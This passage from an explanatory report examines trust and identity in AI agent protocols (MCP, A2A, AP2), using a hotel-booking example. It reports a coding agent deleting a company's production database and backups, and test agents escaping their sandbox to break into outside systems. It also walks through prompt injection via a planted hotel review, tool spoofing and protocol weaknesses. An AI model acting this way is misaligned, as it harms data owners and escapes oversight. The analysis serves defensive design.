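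A host could also watch for dangerous combinations of tools. The March post quotes a suggestion to label tools by whether they read private data, take in untrusted content, or can send information out. The host would never let an agent do all three in one task without asking a person. An agent under this rule could read Anna's mail and summarize it, but after reading a stranger's email it would need her approval to send anything. Like CaMeL's policies, the rule doesn't require the model to detect an attack, but it does depend on accurate labels. A malicious server that labels its own tools can leave out the label that would stop it.

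The NSA also wants MCP messages to have signatures and expiry times. MCP relies on encrypting each connection, which at best authenticates each hop separately. A server that receives Anna's requests through her employer's gateway may be unable to identify the program that wrote them. These additions would let the server verify the original sender and detect messages that were changed or resent. They would not have stopped postmark-mcp, which could have signed every message correctly.

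Remote attestation is a more promising defense against a dishonest or altered server. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (Forough, Kogias and Haddadi, 2026) surveys this technique, in which special hardware runs the server's program in a protected area and produces cryptographic evidence of exactly which program it is. Anna's host could check this evidence before sending private data, and refuse if the program had changed since she approved it. Some of the hardware seems ready for limited uses, but Forough and colleagues found no established system that covers a whole agent and its tools. The evidence also only identifies the program, so with postmark-mcp, someone would still have had to read the code and notice the hidden recipient.

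## 2025 to 2026: Agents delegate to agents of other organizations

An MCP server usually handles one call at a time and leaves the decisions to Anna's agent, whereas another company's agent can take over a whole task, decide how to do it, and pass parts of it to agents that Anna has never heard of. Google introduced Agent2Agent (A2A) for this kind of delegation in April 2025, with support from more than 50 technology companies, and handed it to the Linux Foundation two months later. Common standards are meant to spare businesses from building each connection between agents separately (Axios, *Google-backed agentic A2A protocol gets a new home*, 2026).

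The designers of A2A assumed that companies would not want to show each other how their agents work. The client, meaning whoever hands over the task, learns what the other agent offers and how the task is going, but not which model the agent runs, what it remembers or which tools it uses. A2A Project's *Enterprise-Ready Features for A2A Agents* calls such agents "opaque" and treats them as ordinary business applications on the web. The comparison is reasonable in that a bank's customers can't see into its computers either, but an agent may decide for itself to send a request on to other companies, which a bank's website doesn't normally do.

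### A room in Lisbon

Suppose Anna asks her agent for a quiet hotel room in Lisbon for two nights, at no more than $200 a night. Her agent gives the task to a travel company's booking agent, which asks a hotel's agent for a room.

Anna's agent first gets the booking agent's Agent Card, a document listing an A2A agent's identity, skills, address and login requirements. According to A2A Project's *Agent Discovery*, her agent can fetch the card from a standard location on the travel company's website or find it in a catalog. The card describes an agent that compares hotel prices and requires clients to log in. Anna signs in to her travel account, outside A2A, and her agent attaches the resulting token to every request.

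Her agent then sends a message describing the room she wants. The booking agent opens a task and occasionally reports the task's state, such as working or completed. Meanwhile, it fetches the hotel's card, logs in with the travel company's credentials, and sends a message to the hotel's agent. The hotel's agent reserves a room and returns a confirmation, which the booking agent passes to Anna's agent.

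| Step | What the receiver can check | What it takes on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Anna's agent reads the booking agent's card | The card came from the travel company's web address, if her agent fetched it there | The booking agent has the skills it lists |
| The booking agent receives Anna's request | The login belongs to Anna's travel account | Anna wants this room, and nobody planted the request in her mail |
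| The hotel's agent receives the booking agent's request | The login belongs to the travel company | A guest called Anna asked for the room |
| Anna's agent receives the confirmation | It came from the travel company | The hotel really issued it |

The hotel's agent sees Anna only as a name in the travel company's message. It cannot tell whether she has an agent, or whether the request passed through one company or four. This is because A2A Project's *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* handles identity in the connection that carries a message, not in the message itself. Each login therefore reaches only the next agent in the chain.

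In the notation of Lampson and colleagues, let *T* be Anna's agent, *B* the booking agent and *s* the request for a room. At best, the hotel's agent receives

*B* | *T* | Anna says *s*

The login shows the hotel that *B* is speaking. To conclude that Anna says *s*, the hotel has to assume both that *B* reports *T* correctly and that *T* reports Anna correctly, and A2A gives it no evidence for either assumption.

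This hardly matters for an ordinary booking. Hotels have long accepted reservations from travel agents without calling the guest, because they have a contract with the travel agent and know whom to bill. It matters much more when a request concerns something Anna already has. If the booking agent asks the hotel to cancel her stay or send a copy of her last bill, the hotel needs to know that Anna wants this, and the travel company's login can't confirm that.

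### What a signature on the card adds

Companies can choose whether to sign their Agent Cards, but the specification recommends that clients verify at least one signature before trusting a card. Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations* lists signed cards among the features of version 1.0, the first stable version. According to a post from the Agentic AI Foundation, two of the software libraries for A2A already include the cryptography, so developers who use them don't have to write it themselves.

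A signature adds fairly little when Anna's agent fetches the card from the travel company's own website, because the encrypted connection already shows whose website it is. The signature is more useful when the card comes from a catalog, because the connection then proves only that the catalog is genuine. A signature can show that nobody altered the card on its way to the catalog.

The signature protects Anna's agent against a forged card only if the agent checks it with a key from a source it already trusts. The specification allows this but doesn't require it. A card may include a web address where clients can find the key, but a forger who writes a card also chooses the address, so the signature will pass the check.

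### Permission that travels up the chain

During a task, the hotel's agent may need something only Anna can give, such as access to her loyalty account. A2A lets it pause the task and ask for authorization. The booking agent can then pause its own task and pass the request to Anna's agent, which asks Anna.

This feature is sensible, because the alternative is to give every agent broad permissions in advance in case it needs them. But AGNTCY's *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026) points out that version 1.0 doesn't define what such a permission covers, how long it lasts or how anyone can revoke it. AGNTCY, which develops identity tools for agents and so has an interest in the gap, describes the omission as deliberate. If Anna lets the hotel use her loyalty points for this stay, the standard alone doesn't stop the hotel's agent from using the same permission next month.

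The A2A specification requires an agent that needs a permission to arrange to receive it outside the A2A messages, unless the companies have agreed otherwise. Every agent in the chain could read a permission sent in those messages. The specification recommends a secure connection for the delivery. If companies agree to send permissions back through the chain, it recommends that they encrypt them and tie them to the agent that asked, but requires neither.

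### A search for gaps in the rules

In September 2026, Lotfi, Rahman and colleagues (2026) tried in *A2ABREAK* to separate faults in the standard from problems that careful developers could avoid by following its advice. They assumed that every party obeys all the requirements and recommendations of version 1.0 and turns on every optional protection, including signed cards. They counted something as a weakness only if it violated a security goal stated in the specification and no rule, mandatory or not, prevented it.

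The researchers first turned the specification into a map of everything that can happen between two agents. Language models extracted 929 statements from the text, and people checked the results between stages. Only 283 of these statements described a state, such as a task waiting for authorization, or a change from one state to another. After the researchers removed duplicates, the map had 37 states and 76 transitions. They then used a language model to search it for sequences of permitted steps that end in harm.

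Five searches produced 17 candidates, and an automated check rejected one. Three of the researchers reviewed the other 16 by hand. They confirmed 11, found that existing rules already prevented four, and identified one as a duplicate. Excluding the duplicate, 11 of 15 were correct, which gives the paper's reported precision of 73.3 percent.

The paper also gives an F1 score of 84.6 percent, a measure that combines precision with recall, the share of all real weaknesses that a method finds. This number is less informative than it looks. With a precision *P* of 11/15 and a recall *R*, the score is

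F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

and it comes to 84.6 percent only if *R* is 1. In other words, the score assumes that the searches missed nothing. Nobody knows how many weaknesses the specification has, so the precision is the number to rely on, and even that depends on the judgment of reviewers who had designed the method.

The map seems to have been important. When the researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6 only the specification and asked it for weaknesses, it proposed nine in two attempts, and all nine broke some rule the model had overlooked. A full run of A2ABreak cost about $41 in model fees. At that price, the standard's maintainers could repeat the analysis for every new version, although an attacker could afford it too.

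The study examined a specification, so a particular product may not have all 11 weaknesses. A company can add a check that the specification leaves out. The maintainers could also object that the specification leaves authorization to developers on purpose. Lotfi and colleagues reject this defense where the text sets a goal but gives no means of reaching it. Whether they are right depends on who can supply the missing check, which differs considerably among the three weaknesses they describe in detail.

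### Conversations without an owner

A2A lets an agent group related tasks into one conversation, so that the booking agent can remember next month that Anna likes quiet rooms. The specification requires agents to limit access to each task, but not to the conversation that contains it. Another logged-in customer of the travel company could add a task to Anna's conversation if they knew its identifier. The agent's replies might reveal what Anna had said, and the added task could affect how the agent handles her later requests.

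The stranger would first need to get the identifier. If the travel company uses long random ones, they are practically impossible to guess, so the identifier would have to leak. But identifiers appear in logs and pass between programs, so relying on them instead of checking who has access is a mistake. MCP's maintainers warn developers against doing the same with the reference numbers that replaced sessions.

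The travel company can protect its customers from this without any change to A2A by recording who started each conversation and refusing everyone else access unless that person has shared it. MuleSoft, which sells software for connecting business systems, has a product that already ties an agent's memory to the authenticated user. If the product can't establish who the user is, the memory stays off.

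### The requester who disappears

No single company can fix the loss of information about who originally made a request. Lotfi and colleagues found no standard place in A2A for the identity of the person who started a task, or for a list of the agents that have handled it since. When the request for Anna's loyalty account reaches her, it appears to come from her own agent, and she can't verify that the hotel asked for it. The hotel's agent normally has to include an explanation, but this is ordinary text that the booking agent could change before Anna sees it.

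A dishonest booking agent could therefore ask for access that the hotel never needed, or keep a permission it relayed and reuse it. The specification's rule about delivering permissions separately doesn't help Anna much, because she would have to know which agent to deliver them to.

The researchers propose a signed record that stays with the task and shows who started it and which agents passed it on. Credentials would then work only for the agent that requested them. Every agent in the chain would have to support the record, so A2A faces the same problem that held back authentication between telephone operators. Longer chains make the problem worse. If 30 percent of agents supported the record, three agents chosen at random would all support it only 2.7 percent of the time (0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.027).

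Some companies pass the requester's identity between agents within their own systems. Solace's *Agent-to-Agent Protocol*, the documentation for a messaging product, describes a user identifier and a fixed tracking number that accompany each message. This should make it much easier for a company to investigate its own agents. But if such an identifier reached an outside hotel without a signature, the hotel would again have to trust the sender.

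### Skills that nobody has tested

Anna's agent chose the booking agent because its card listed the right skills. The company that published the card wrote that list itself, and nothing in A2A tests whether it is accurate. A signature on the card identifies the publisher but doesn't verify the claims. An agent that can't compare prices could accept the task, keep Anna's travel dates and payment details, and return a made-up answer in the correct format. The other agents would not detect the error.

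This risk differs from that of hiring a plumber from an advertisement, partly because an agent may choose dozens of helpers in a day without anybody looking at them. The work is also harder to judge. Anna would notice a leaking pipe, but she can't see which hotels the booking agent compared, or whether it compared any.

Lotfi and colleagues suggest that an independent body could test an agent and sign a statement about its skills. Clients would have to see this statement before delegating a sensitive task. The researchers acknowledge that it would not cover what the agent does with Anna's data afterwards. For some tasks, a simpler protection is to check the result with somebody else. Anna's agent could ask the hotel directly whether her reservation exists, if the hotel is willing to answer the agent.

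Lotfi and colleagues built small mathematical models of these three flaws and checked them with standard software. Each flaw appeared in the models despite A2A's existing protections and disappeared when they added the proposed fix. They haven't yet tested whether the fixes would work smoothly with existing A2A software. They reported the two flaws they consider most severe, the unowned conversations and the lost requester, to A2A's maintainers, and are working with the project's technical steering committee on changes to the specification.

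### When another agent writes the prompt

All of this concerns who sent a message. The hotel's agent also has to read the message, which enters a language model's context as text.

Each A2A message labels its speaker as either "user" or "agent". The client is the user, even when the client is software. This is harmless in itself, but the hotel's developers must decide how to label the text when they pass it to their model. OpenAI's instruction hierarchy, for example, trained models to rank a user's instructions above anything that arrives through a tool. If the hotel's software keeps the label "user", the model may give the booking agent's words the weight of a person's request. If the software labels them as tool output, the model may ignore requests it is supposed to carry out.

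A planted instruction could gain authority as it moves along the chain. Suppose somebody hides an instruction in an online hotel review. When a travel company's booking agent reads the review, the instruction is only a stranger's text. But if the agent treats it as a real instruction and includes it in its next request, it reaches the hotel under the travel company's login. A signature on that request would be valid, since nobody has forged anything. Lotfi and colleagues leave to future research how far instructions planted in a tool can influence what agents delegate.

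The hotel can reduce the damage without knowing where a sentence came from. It can restrict the travel company's login to that company's own bookings and use ordinary software to enforce the restriction. The planted order might still cancel some of those bookings, but it couldn't affect other guests' bookings.

### Four standards compared

*Security Threat Modeling for Emerging AI-Agent Protocols* (Anbiaee, Rabbani and colleagues, February 2026) compared A2A with MCP and two less familiar standards, Agora and the Agent Network Protocol (ANP). Agora lets agents negotiate how they will communicate, partly in ordinary language, and save the agreed rules in documents that other agents can reuse. ANP gives each agent a cryptographic identity without relying on a central authority.

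The researchers, from the University of New Brunswick and Mastercard, chose 12 weaknesses, four each for setting up a system, running it and updating it. They rated the likelihood and impact of each from 1 to 3 and multiplied the two. A product of 1 or 2 meant low risk, 3 or 4 medium, and 6 or 9 high. MCP and Agora generally did worst, A2A was in the middle, and ANP did best on identity. None of the four protocols had a low risk throughout.

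These ratings are expert judgments based on how the standards work. The researchers say they could not use records of real incidents because the protocols had "limited public deployments". They describe A2A's cards as unsigned, but the specification makes signing optional, so a company that signs its cards deserves a somewhat better rating than the paper gives.

A2A's "medium" risk rating depends largely on the view that its logins keep damage local, since a stolen token may compromise one agent without giving access to the rest. That is plausible for access, but Lotfi and colleagues describe a different harm, in which a false result passes from agent to agent and each one builds on it. Limiting a token's access doesn't stop a made-up confirmation from spreading this way, so A2A is probably riskier than "medium" when the chain of agents is long.

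Stronger identities would solve only part of the problem. ANP's cryptographic identities make it hard to impersonate a known agent, but Anbiaee and colleagues note that agents using ANP also declare their own capabilities. Anna's agent could verify whose booking agent it had found, but not whether that agent was any good.

The paper's one experiment was on MCP. A test program had to send a payment request to an approved provider while a hostile server offered a tool with the same name. The program made the choice 100 times under each of several rules:

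| How the program chose | Requests that went to the hostile server |
|---|---|
| First on the list, approved provider listed first | 0 of 100 |
| First on the list, hostile server listed first | 100 of 100 |
| Best description, approved provider's more convincing | 0 of 100 |
| Best description, hostile server's more convincing | 100 of 100 |
| Identical descriptions, random choice | 52 of 100 |

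The results follow almost directly from the selection rules, and the last result is about what a coin toss would give. They show that the rules were unsafe, but they do not measure how often real agents make this mistake. Anbiaee and colleagues did not run the test on A2A, which would have needed a different setup. But an agent that picks a booking agent by comparing cards also relies on descriptions written by the companies that want the work.

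### How close is this to Diameter?

In A2A, as in Diameter, the 4G roaming protocol, each party authenticates its neighbor and has to trust anyone further away. Both protocols also let the companies that use them decide whether to adopt important protections, and operators' record with Diameter suggests that this approach works poorly.

The hotel's agent can have less information about a request's origin than a 4G operator has. A Diameter message names its supposed sender, which investigators can compare with other records, as Citizen Lab did. An A2A message need not name anyone beyond the last agent, so the hotel may have nothing to compare. But a false origin can't mislead a hotel that doesn't rely on one, and the hotel can instead treat every request as the travel company's own and hold the company responsible for it.

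Old versions may also cause trouble. An A2A agent can offer several versions of the standard at once, and it must assume version 0.3 when a client doesn't specify one. This keeps older software working, much as telephone operators kept 2G and 3G. If the maintainers add a protection in a later version, companies will have to stop accepting earlier versions before they can rely on it.

The comparison is also unfair to A2A because A2A has protections that SS7 lacked. A2A agents in real use must encrypt their connections and authenticate every request they receive. Clients should also check the other side's certificate, which a recognized authority issues to whoever controls a web address. SS7 operators took the sender's address on trust. To pose as the hotel, an impostor would have to take over its web address or get a false certificate, and to pose as the travel company, they would have to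 steal its credentials. Thieves do manage this, as Mittwald's customers found, but it is much harder than typing in a false address.

A2A's protections are also more likely to stay on than Diameter's were, because they come from the web, where encryption is normal and browsers warn people when it is missing. A developer who puts an agent on an ordinary web host gets most of them without having to persuade a foreign partner to do the same.

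The hotel can also refuse requests more freely than a telephone operator with customers abroad. It can accept requests from three travel companies it knows and ignore everyone else, and at worst it will lose some bookings. It can cancel one company's login without affecting the other two.

On the other hand, joining the web is far easier than joining SS7 was. Anyone can register a web address and get a certificate in minutes, without convincing an operator to connect them. The certificate proves that the address is genuine but is no evidence that its owner is honest. The web's protections are therefore good at keeping out someone impersonating the travel company, but they can't stop the real company from selling Anna's passport number.

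### How many companies use it?

The Agentic AI Foundation, which hosts A2A, wrote in August 2026 that more than 150 organizations backed the standard and that it was in production use in supply chains, financial services and mobile platforms. But an organization can back a standard without using it, and production use can stay within one company, as when a bank's customer service agent delegates to the same bank's fraud agent. There seems to be no independent count of the tasks that agents delegate between organizations.

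One team's account, also published by the Agentic AI Foundation, shows more clearly when companies need the standard. The team adopted A2A for three purposes but admits that connections it designed itself would have worked for two. Only the third involved agents that outsiders had built. "You can't import a stranger's agent," the team writes. "You can only call it." Those calls require a standard that neither side wrote specifically for the other.

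Even this is far from Anna's agent choosing an unknown booking agent from a catalog. Most A2A traffic today probably stays within one company or runs between companies that already have a contract, where checking the immediate neighbor is often enough. If so, few people depend yet on the guarantees that A2A lacks, and the maintainers can still add them fairly easily. When 3GPP specified its protection for SS7 messages in 2001, hundreds of operators were already connected without it.

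## 2025 to 2026: Who admits agents and who answers for them

When a travel company's agent asks a Lisbon hotel for a copy of Anna's last bill, the hotel can tell which company is asking but not whether Anna agreed. Telephone operators had the same problem with SS7 requests about their customers. Several groups have designed delegation credentials, which are signed documents that would show the hotel that Anna agreed. A credential is only as reliable as its issuer, so somebody also has to decide which issuers and agents to accept, and who pays when one of them causes harm.

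### One token, two names

Many agents use their owner's login. In *Your Agent Is Impersonating You*, Darinor (2026) imagines an agent that follows instructions on a web page and exports a customer list. In this scenario, the company's log shows only an employee with valid access. NIST's August 2026 post *Back to the Future* treats this as a new form of password sharing, which makes it hard to tell afterwards who did what.

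A delegation credential names the person and the agent separately. For Anna's trip it might state that:

- Anna gives the permission
- the travel company's booking agent may use it
- the agent may reserve one room in Lisbon for two nights, at up to $200 a night
- the permission ends on Friday at noon

It also contains a public key, which matches a secret key that only the booking agent has. An issuer, such as the company that runs Anna's login, signs the whole document.

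The hotel looks up the issuer's public key and checks that the signature is valid, the credential hasn't expired and the permission covers the request. The booking agent then has to sign something new with its secret key. A thief who had copied only the credential couldn't do that, whereas the tokens stolen from Mittwald's customers worked for anyone who had them. The hotel can make these checks even if it has never dealt with the travel company.

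Without the credential, the hotel has to assume that every agent in the chain correctly reported what the previous one said. With it, if *I* is the issuer, *B* the booking agent and *s* the request, the hotel receives

*I* says that *B* speaks for Anna about *s* until Friday

and has to assume only that *I* is entitled to say so. This helps most when the request has passed through several companies. But a careless issuer could vouch for permissions that nobody gave, much as Lingo gave an A to calls with a spoofed number.

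Darinor points out that an OAuth standard from January 2020 already identifies both the person and the software acting for them in one token, but that most agent software doesn't use it. When several agents act in turn, the token can list them all, though Darinor writes that nobody yet enforces the chain.

### Less authority at each step

The booking agent may need to pass part of its permission to a payment agent. It should be able to pass on less than Anna gave it, but never more. If *P*₀ is the set of actions Anna allowed, and each later agent adds its own limits *P*₁, *P*₂, …, *Pₙ*, the hotel should accept only actions that belong to every set:

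*P*₀ ∩ *P*₁ ∩ *P*₂ ∩ … ∩ *Pₙ*

Anna allowed a reservation at any Lisbon hotel within her budget. The booking agent might let the payment agent pay $360 to one particular hotel. If the payment agent then claims it may also read Anna's loyalty account, the claim has no effect, because her original permission didn't include that. To apply the rule, the hotel has to see all the signed limits or rely on an issuer that has compared them.

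Software can compare prices and dates, but it can't reliably compare purposes. AGNTCY notes that the goal of a delegated task is written in ordinary prose, and that no later system can test a request against it. Anna's wish for a quiet room may therefore reach the hotel without limiting anything.

A2A makes the comparison harder because its messages have no standard field for the operation the sender wants. The receiving agent has to infer it from the text. AGNTCY proposes an extension in which the sender declares the operation in advance. The receiver could use this declaration to refuse additional work, but not to grant anything the sender wasn't already allowed to do, because an agent could then give itself authority just by declaring an operation.

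### Cancelling a permission

Sometimes a permission has to end early, such as when someone takes over the agent. An issuer can make its credentials expire quickly or publish a list of cancelled ones for receivers to check.

*Cryptographically Secure Agent-to-Agent Communication in Multi-Agent Systems* (Budzyn, Brodzik and Szczepkowski, 2026) combines the two. The researchers, who work for the telephone company Orange, would give an agent credentials that last only as long as its task. Participants would share a ledger that records cancellations, so monitoring software could cancel all of a compromised agent's credentials at once. The agent also could not renew the certificate it uses to open connections, but its current certificate would work until it expired unless the other side checked the ledger each time.

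Checking a list takes time, and an issuer that runs the list may learn where Anna's agent is shopping. But without a check, a cancelled credential keeps working until it expires. If it lasts *L* minutes and Anna cancels it at a random moment, it works for another *L*/2 minutes on average. AgentLair, which sells identity tokens for agents, issues tokens that last an hour by default and that any service can verify without contacting the company. If services relied on expiry alone, a cancelled token would work for about 30 more minutes on average.

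That is far better than the eight days Mittwald's attacker had, but agents can do a lot of damage in half an hour. *SS7 Was the First Agent Trust Crisis*, an article by Pico promoting AgentLair, describes a coding agent that took nine seconds to delete the production database and backups of a company called PocketOS. No practical cancellation system would have reacted in time, but a credential that didn't allow the agent to delete data could have prevented the deletion.

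### What companies can already use

AGNTCY has released tools for identifying agents, along with a permission system it calls task-based access control. An administrator can allow an agent to use one tool, forbid another and require a person's approval for a third. The system checks these rules on every call, so a change takes effect on the next call without waiting for the current token to expire.

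Despite the name, these permissions belong to the agent and last until somebody changes them. AGNTCY is still designing a credential that covers a single task. In its example, an engineer asks an agent to find out why an online checkout is slow. That agent passes the work to a specialist agent, which needs permission to restart the payment service. The engineer would approve that one restart, and the permission would end with the task. AGNTCY says three parts are missing: a way for the first agent to declare what should be done, a connection between the engineer's approval and A2A's paused task, and the credential itself.

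The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google introduced in September 2025, applies signed permissions to shopping. In the original design, Anna can sign an "intent mandate" that lets her agent buy something later within limits she sets, such as two concert tickets for no more than $150. If she is present for the purchase, she signs a "cart mandate" for specific items at a set price. The merchant signs the cart too, which makes it harder for either side to dispute the price afterwards. Pico reports that Google donated AP2 in April 2026 to the FIDO Alliance, an industry group that develops login standards, and that sixty organizations backed the protocol. Their support doesn't show how many purchases use it. In August, NIST said FIDO's separate work on tying an agent's login to its user's identity was still in its early phases.

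More is available inside a single company, where one department can issue every credential and decide who accepts it. For that setting, NIST recommends existing standards for identifying programs and giving them short-lived permissions. *Workload Authorization Grant* (Carleton, 2026), a draft from an Anthropic engineer, extends these standards to platforms that host many agents for each customer. Each agent would get an identifier that the platform could never reassign, so a new agent couldn't inherit an old one's permissions. Telephone numbers do get reassigned, and a number's new owner may receive login codes meant for the previous owner.

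Academic designs are more ambitious. *A Novel Zero-Trust Identity Framework for Agentic AI* (2025) proposes a naming service that would help agents find each other by their abilities, and a single control layer that could cancel an agent's access across different protocols. Such systems may be slow. Pico cites measurements in which AgentDID, a research scheme, took 13.5 seconds from start to finish. Anna could wait that long for a hotel booking, but a hundred checks made one after another would take over 22 minutes.

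### Open doors, registries and clubs

A hotel that accepts delegation credentials still has to choose which issuers and agents it will deal with. It could decide for itself, rely on a registry that vets agents, or accept only members of a closed group:

| | Who vets | Who can expel | Who is liable for harm | Who is shut out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open entry | Each receiver, if anyone | Nobody, though each receiver can refuse an agent | Whoever the victim can find and hold responsible | Almost nobody |
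| Curated registry | The registry | The registry, but a removed agent may still be reachable elsewhere | The agent's owner, and the registry if it has accepted liability | Those who can't pass or afford the checks |
| Closed club | The members or their governing body | The club, or members who disconnect | Whoever the members' contracts name | Anyone the members won't sponsor |

A2A lets anyone with a web address publish an agent. SS7 began as a closed network, and its members kept answering each other's requests even after leasing and resale of access had let in companies that none of them had vetted. American telephone companies use something like a curated registry for signed calls, though its entry checks are weak.

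Some plans for agent registries separate finding an agent from vetting it. AGNTCY offers a directory that several organizations can run together. Its badges prove who published an agent's description, but AGNTCY stresses that each company must decide whether to trust a badge's issuer. At the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, a proposal called DAWN would use the internet's existing address system to find agents. Forkast lists Huawei, China Mobile, Nokia and Deutsche Telekom among DAWN's supporters. Anna's agent could find many more booking agents this way without learning whether any of them was honest.

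A registry's power to expel matters at least as much as its entry checks. In *Lessons Learned from Certificate Governance for Telephone Numbers*, Wendt (2026) says that if no one can revoke a certificate, "it is just a token." Wendt wants every agent's credentials to be traceable to a person or company that some country can punish, and uses telephone country codes as a model. But country codes have not reliably shown who is responsible. Jersey shares +44 with Britain but has its own regulator, and Citizen Lab found many operators' addresses in tracking requests but could not prove who had sent them.

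Companies can also admit agents for some purposes and refuse them for others. Personal Agent Protocol describes a hotel that lets any agent search for rooms, shows reservations only after the user signs in, and takes bookings only with the user's approval. The hotel can allow searches without checking the agent against a registry. This works well for small companies whose agents would struggle to join a members-only group, but a dishonest agent could still misuse whatever the user lets it see.

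### When the agent spends too much

Heather Flanagan, a consultant on identity standards, thinks liability may be the best reason to identify agents. In *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, Flanagan (2026) asks who is responsible if an agent exceeds its owner's budget or buys something the owner prohibited.

A delegation credential could settle some of these disputes. If Anna's credential allows $200 a night and the hotel charges $300, the hotel has accepted a request that exceeds the credential's limit. But if the credential allows $500 because Anna clicked "approve" without reading it, the credential is evidence against her. NIST warns that people approve requests by reflex when agents ask too often, so a signed approval may prove that Anna clicked but not that she understood. Law or contract still has to determine whether she, the hotel or the maker of her agent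 pays.

SS7's members had contracts that assigned liability to each other, but those contracts gave the people whose phones were tracked no obvious way to recover their losses. A club for agents could have the same flaw unless its rules cover customers as well as members.

### What the standards bodies had decided

By early December 2026, the main standards bodies had mostly agreed to build on existing login standards, but none had finished a credential that agents could use between organizations.

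NIST published its draft paper on agent identity in February and received more than 600 formal responses, according to Identiverse's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (2026). Its August post concludes that future agent protocols should build on existing standards. In September NIST (2026) finalized guidelines on protecting access tokens, and in October it published design principles for agent identity. Its project to demonstrate the technology with working systems was still only planned in November.

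The IETF has gone furthest with a guide to combining existing standards. One of its working groups has adopted the original draft, *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026), which means the group will work on it and the text can still change. The IETF's members agree less about how agents should communicate. Hayes reports for Forkast that participants at a July meeting voted 154 to 51 to form a working group on the subject, but 124 to 38 against the scope its organizers had proposed.

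In November the IETF held an exploratory session on recording who had delegated what to whom. Its agenda barred participants from presenting draft solutions, so the work was at a very early stage. The IETF has no authority over MCP or A2A. The organizers of the July session told participants they could coordinate with those projects but "cannot direct" them.

The OpenID Foundation, which develops standards for signing in to websites, argued in October 2025 that agents should act with delegated authority and stop impersonating their users. In a March 2026 submission to NIST, the OpenID Foundation (2026) warned that both users and AI agents expect more of identity systems than companies have actually put in place. It has since begun work that draws on a proposal by Dick Hardt called AAuth. A different proposal, also called AAuth, would extend OAuth, as Flanagan (2026) explains in *Do We Need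 New Protocols, or Better Architecture?*

The Linux Foundation's projects A2A and AGNTCY have not settled the central question. A2A lets an agent pause to ask for permission but still doesn't define the permission it gets. AGNTCY is trying to define it, but A2A's users don't have to adopt the result.

### The case that agents are repeating SS7

Pico argues that SS7 relied on its membership list instead of authentication, and that once the list had grown, fixing this meant coordinating thousands of operators in hundreds of jurisdictions. Agent protocols are now spreading among companies that don't know each other either. It is therefore easiest to require verified identity before everyone depends on systems that lack it. 3GPP's protection from 2001, which went unused, strongly supports this.

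But Pico overstates how final such early choices are. American telephone companies began signing calls decades after they adopted caller ID, and more than half of the calls that TransNexus measured now arrive signed. Pico also puts Simjacker's reach at about a billion phones, well above AdaptiveMobile's own estimate.

Pico cites a February 2026 survey by Gravitee, a software company, in which 45.6 percent of organizations still gave agents access through shared keys and only 22 percent treated agents as having identities of their own. These figures support a different conclusion from Pico's. Many of these organizations could have used OAuth, which has existed for years, and they needed to use that available protection whatever else the protocols lacked.

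People who draw the telephone comparison often sell identity products. AgentLair issues identity tokens, and Wendt is a vice president at Somos, which runs registries of telephone numbers and sells identity services. Other identity companies have sent NIST their views on agent identity, including Persona (2026) and SpruceID (*Comments on Concept Paper*, 2026). These companies have a commercial reason to favor early and compulsory identity checks. They may still be right, and people who run telephone registries know these failures well.

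Sources with a smaller commercial stake support part of the case. In *A Trust and Authentication Framework for Cross-Domain Agent-to-Agent Communications*, King, Ramdhany and Liu (2026) find no common baseline for identity, delegation and cancellation between organizations. King works at Lancaster University and Ramdhany at the BBC, though Liu works for the equipment maker Huawei. NIST, which has no identity product to sell, says that companies deploying agents are again putting features ahead of security. These sources support the claim that something is missing, but they don't show that every agent needs a verified identity before the protocols can safely spread.

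### What the web already provides

Kasselman and colleagues set out to show how much existing standards can do without a new protocol. Web services already encrypt connections, check who controls an address and issue tokens that grant limited access. Developers know these tools, and engineers have spent years finding their faults. A new identity system would have undiscovered faults, and companies might wait for it instead of replacing their shared keys now.

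Employees of OpenAI and Amazon's cloud business helped write the draft, as did employees of Okta and Ping Identity, which sell login systems based on the standards it recommends. NIST's agreement is therefore better evidence for this view than the number of authors.

Existing standards are weakest between organizations. Fayad (2026), in *Approaches to Agentic AI Identity Management*, a presentation for the group AI Commons, lists chains of several agents among the things OAuth doesn't cover. Registration is another obstacle. If 100 companies ran ten agents each, and every agent had to register separately with each of the other 99 companies, they would need 99,000 registrations. Publishing one signed description of each agent at its own web address would take only 1,000 documents. MCP already recommends such documents, which suggests that extending the web's tools can close at least some of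 the gaps.

The problem is more basic for ordinary customers. NIST points out that if a customer gives an agent her password, the company may be unable to tell the agent from the customer. Giving agents their own credentials won't help if customers still find it easier to share their passwords.

### A valid credential and a deleted database

Identity checks also do little about an agent that is authorized to connect but then does the wrong thing. The PocketOS agent used a genuine token, and the system it connected to allowed deletion. Giving the agent a separate name would have improved the log, but the agent would still have deleted the database. Similarly, in Darinor's example, a token naming both the employee and the agent would help investigators but wouldn't stop the export.

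Narrower permissions would do more. PocketOS's agent could have worked with a token that didn't permit deleting production data, and an agent that only had to look up one customer didn't need permission to export the whole list. This answers much of the objection, but someone has to know in advance what the task requires. If the agent's job is to send customer lists to business partners, a planted instruction might change only the recipient.

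AGNTCY describes a case that is harder to prevent. In an OpenAI security evaluation, agents trying to solve a test escaped their restricted environment through an unknown software flaw, reached the internet and got into systems of the AI company Hugging Face. AGNTCY cites this as a reason to limit an agent's permissions to its task. Such limits might have kept some credentials out of the agents' reach, but an agent that breaks in through a flaw bypasses permission checks, so sandboxes and repaired software matter more in such cases.

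Even Pico acknowledges that credentials don't show how an agent behaves over time, and suggests keeping a record of its conduct. If someone independent keeps it, the record could expose an agent that repeatedly cheats its users. It would not protect the first victims, and a dishonest owner could start again with a new agent.

### What an ID gives away

Flanagan worries mainly about the people the agents act for. A company may already know from its website that someone looked at flights. An agent's request could also reveal that she has a medical condition, a limited budget and a job interview her employer doesn't know about. If every request carried the same identifier, companies could combine what each had learned about her.

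Signed telephone calls have raised a similar concern. In *STIR/SHAKEN*, a University of Michigan presentation, Brown and Grubbs warn that the signatures leak information about calls and leave lasting proof that they took place. That proof helps investigators, but it also lets anyone who obtains the signed record prove that a call to a clinic or a journalist took place.

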